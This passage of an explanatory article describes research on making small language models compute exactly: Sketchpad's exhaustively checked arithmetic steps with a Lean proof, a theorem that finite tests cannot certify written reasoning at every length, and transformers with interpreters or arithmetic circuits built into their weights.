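Voting makes errors less likely, but Mohsenvand wanted a guarantee against them. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, does arithmetic on a sheet, a grid in which each cell is blank or contains a digit. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a network with 0.8 billion parameters, receives a picture of three cells and a token that names an operation. In one forward pass, it returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code, called the runtime, writes the results on the sheet and shows the network the next three cells. The network receives no other information, so the sheet and the runtime hold all the state.

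For example, 347 × 86 could begin like this:

| Operation | Three cells | Digit | Carry | Next operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 7, 6, blank | 2 | 4 | Add |
| Add to running total | blank, 2, blank | 2 | none | Multiply |
| Multiply | 4, 6, carry 4 | 8 | 2 | Add |
| Add to running total | blank, 8, blank | 8 | none | Multiply |
| Multiply | 3, 6, carry 2 | 0 | 2 | Add |

Only a limited number of three-cell sets can occur. Addition has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases, because each of the two digits can be blank or 0 to 9, with or without a carry. Multiplication has 1,553 cases, and subtraction and division together have 651, for a total of 2,446.

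The original network got 12 of these 2,446 cases right. Mohsenvand trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights equal to 1.2% of the network's size, on these same cases until the network got all of them right.

#### Why 2,446 cases settle every length

Suppose the network is right in all 2,446 cases and the sheet is correct at the start. The first three cells match one of those cases, so the network's output is correct, and the sheet is still correct after the runtime writes that output down. The same argument applies to every later step. The columns of a thousand-digit sum all fall among the same 242 cases.

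Mohsenvand proved this in the proof checker Lean, along with a result about small numerical differences between devices. For each case, the check measures how far the correct token's score is above the next highest. The smallest gap was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry, so the correct token still scores highest as long as every score changes by less than 1.51. When the laptop processed several cases together, no score changed by more than 1.09.

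Other changes can be much larger. In an earlier version, storing the weights with four bits each turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. The check therefore has to run on the device that will do the arithmetic. It took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. On a new graphics chip, the software by default rechecks only the tenth of the cases with the smallest leads, so a user who wants the full guarantee has to request the complete check.

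#### Why no finite test is enough for written reasoning

If a step can also read the earlier steps, its possible inputs no longer form a finite set. Mohsenvand shows what can go wrong with a deliberately faulty network. It starts in state u and should stay there whenever an event occurs. The network gives the correct state a score of R, but an attention head also gives the wrong state a score of

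4Rk / (C + n)

where n is the number of tokens after the first, k is the number of those that are events, and C is a constant in the network's weights. In a long run, about half the tokens are events, so this score approaches 2R and eventually exceeds R. While the text is short, a large C keeps it below R.

If the longest test has 100 tokens, a network with C set to 305 passes every test but fails at step 152. With longer tests, a larger C likewise lets the network pass them all and fail at a later step. The same network is always correct when it is given only the current state and event.

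Passing a finite set of tests therefore cannot by itself guarantee that a model that writes out its reasoning will be right at every length. The theorem does not imply that real models contain such a fault. It also does not rule out proving a model correct from its weights, where the fault in this example would be easy to find.

#### What the proof leaves to ordinary code

The runtime arranges the numbers, copies digits where needed and controls the outer loop of a division. To divide 4,100 by 59, for example, the network first estimates a digit of 8 from 41 and 5. But 8 × 59 is 472, more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow. The borrow signals to the runtime that the estimate is too high, and the network lowers it to 7 and then to 6.

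The Lean proof assumes that these procedures are correct and that they never give the network a set of cells outside the 2,446 cases. The runtime checks the second assumption at every step. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in turning a question into a calculation, because it begins only once the problem is on the sheet.

Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison with ten other models, but it is slow. Each step takes about a tenth of a second on a laptop, and a division to ten decimal places typically took seven seconds. An ordinary table with 2,446 rows could replace the network and give the same answers much faster, and Mohsenvand's test programs use such tables. Sketchpad is therefore more useful for certifying a network's steps than for calculating.

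#### The cost to other abilities

Training for arithmetic made the network worse at other tasks. One early adapter lowered the network's score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 percentage points. The final system can switch the adapter off, which restores the original network exactly, but something then has to decide when the adapter should be on.

Mohsenvand also trained a version that can hold a conversation and call the sheet when a reply needs exact arithmetic. It wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems of kinds it had not seen in training. On GSM8K word problems that had played no part in its development, it scored 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original network. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 46.3%, compared with the original's 48.3%. Its accuracy on word problems also fell when it answered without the sheet, which suggests that the training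 weakened its reasoning.

### A program interpreter in the weights

Sketchpad's network can carry out only the operations in its tables, but a network that contained an interpreter could run any program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) presented a design for such a network. The design sets a transformer's weights directly instead of training them, and puts both the program and its memory into the input. A fixed number of layers carries out each instruction. The output then becomes the next input, which gives the network the sequential steps that a single pass lacks.

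In March 2026, the company Percepta presented a version that writes out its computation as text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that compilers can translate C programs into. To add 3 and 5, the network receives four instructions: store 3, store 5, add, and output the result. It then writes an execution trace with the values 3, 5 and 8, outputs 8 and halts. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

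The network cannot change what it has already written, so to read a value from memory, it has to find where in the trace it last stored that value. Ordinary attention compares the current position with every earlier one, so each read takes longer as the trace grows.

#### Finding a value in logarithmic time

Percepta's attention heads use only two numbers for each position, so every earlier position is a point in a plane. An entry for memory cell j has the point (2j, −j²), and a request for cell i is the direction (i, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the score:

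2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. In a search for cell 5, for example, cells 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The head takes the value from the highest-scoring cell instead of the usual weighted average.

The code that runs the network can find the point with the highest score without calculating every score. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Along this outline, the scores rise to one peak and then fall, so a search can repeatedly rule out about half of the remaining points. For a million points, the search takes about 20 rounds instead of a million comparisons.

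Tzamos reports speeds above 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The system solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional solver program. According to Tzamos, the execution is guaranteed to be correct for any puzzle as long as the compiled program is correct.

#### Is it just another interpreter?

Percepta's system is arguably a conventional interpreter in another form. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, classes it as a dedicated virtual machine and not a general language model. Its hidden state has only 36 numbers, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J, and its weights encode an interpreter instead of knowledge of language. A person or another model still has to write the program and may make mistakes in it.

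Tzamos compares language models that use tools to humans, who have built aeroplanes but still cannot fly themselves. By the same comparison, a separate transformer that runs programs is also an outside tool unless it becomes part of the language model. Tzamos proposes combining the two in the future and says it is still unclear how capable large models with two-number heads would be.

The post also presents the visible trace as an advantage over a tool that returns only a result. An ordinary interpreter can record its steps too, so a visible trace does not require a transformer.

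Sah added exact arithmetic to existing language models by calculating extra weights rather than training them. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B scored 99.17% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 100%. Both scored 100% when the added circuit used more precise numbers. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 worked examples gave scores of 42.2% and 61.7%. The added circuits handle addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers up to a fixed length, and they cannot run loops. The result is still a general language model, but the circuits are far less flexible than Percepta's interpreter.

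### Comparison with an ordinary interpreter

| | MAKER | Sketchpad | Percepta's transformer | Ordinary interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | High probability, if few errors are shared | Exact at every length, if the runtime is correct and the device passes the full check | Exact, if the weights implement the interpreter correctly | Exact, if the interpreter's code is correct |
| Speed | At least three model calls per move | About 0.1 seconds per step | Over 30,000 tokens per second, up to five per instruction | Usually millions of instructions per second or more |
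| Generality | Tasks that divide into steps the model usually gets right | Arithmetic and simple algebra | Programs compiled to WebAssembly | Programs in its language |
| Where the computation takes place | Network chooses and applies moves; code stores the state and counts votes | Network supplies digits and carries; code controls the procedure | Network carries out instructions; code speeds up its lookups | Conventional code on a processor |

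An ordinary interpreter is much faster than the other three and at least as reliable, so someone who only needs the answer has little reason to choose anything else.
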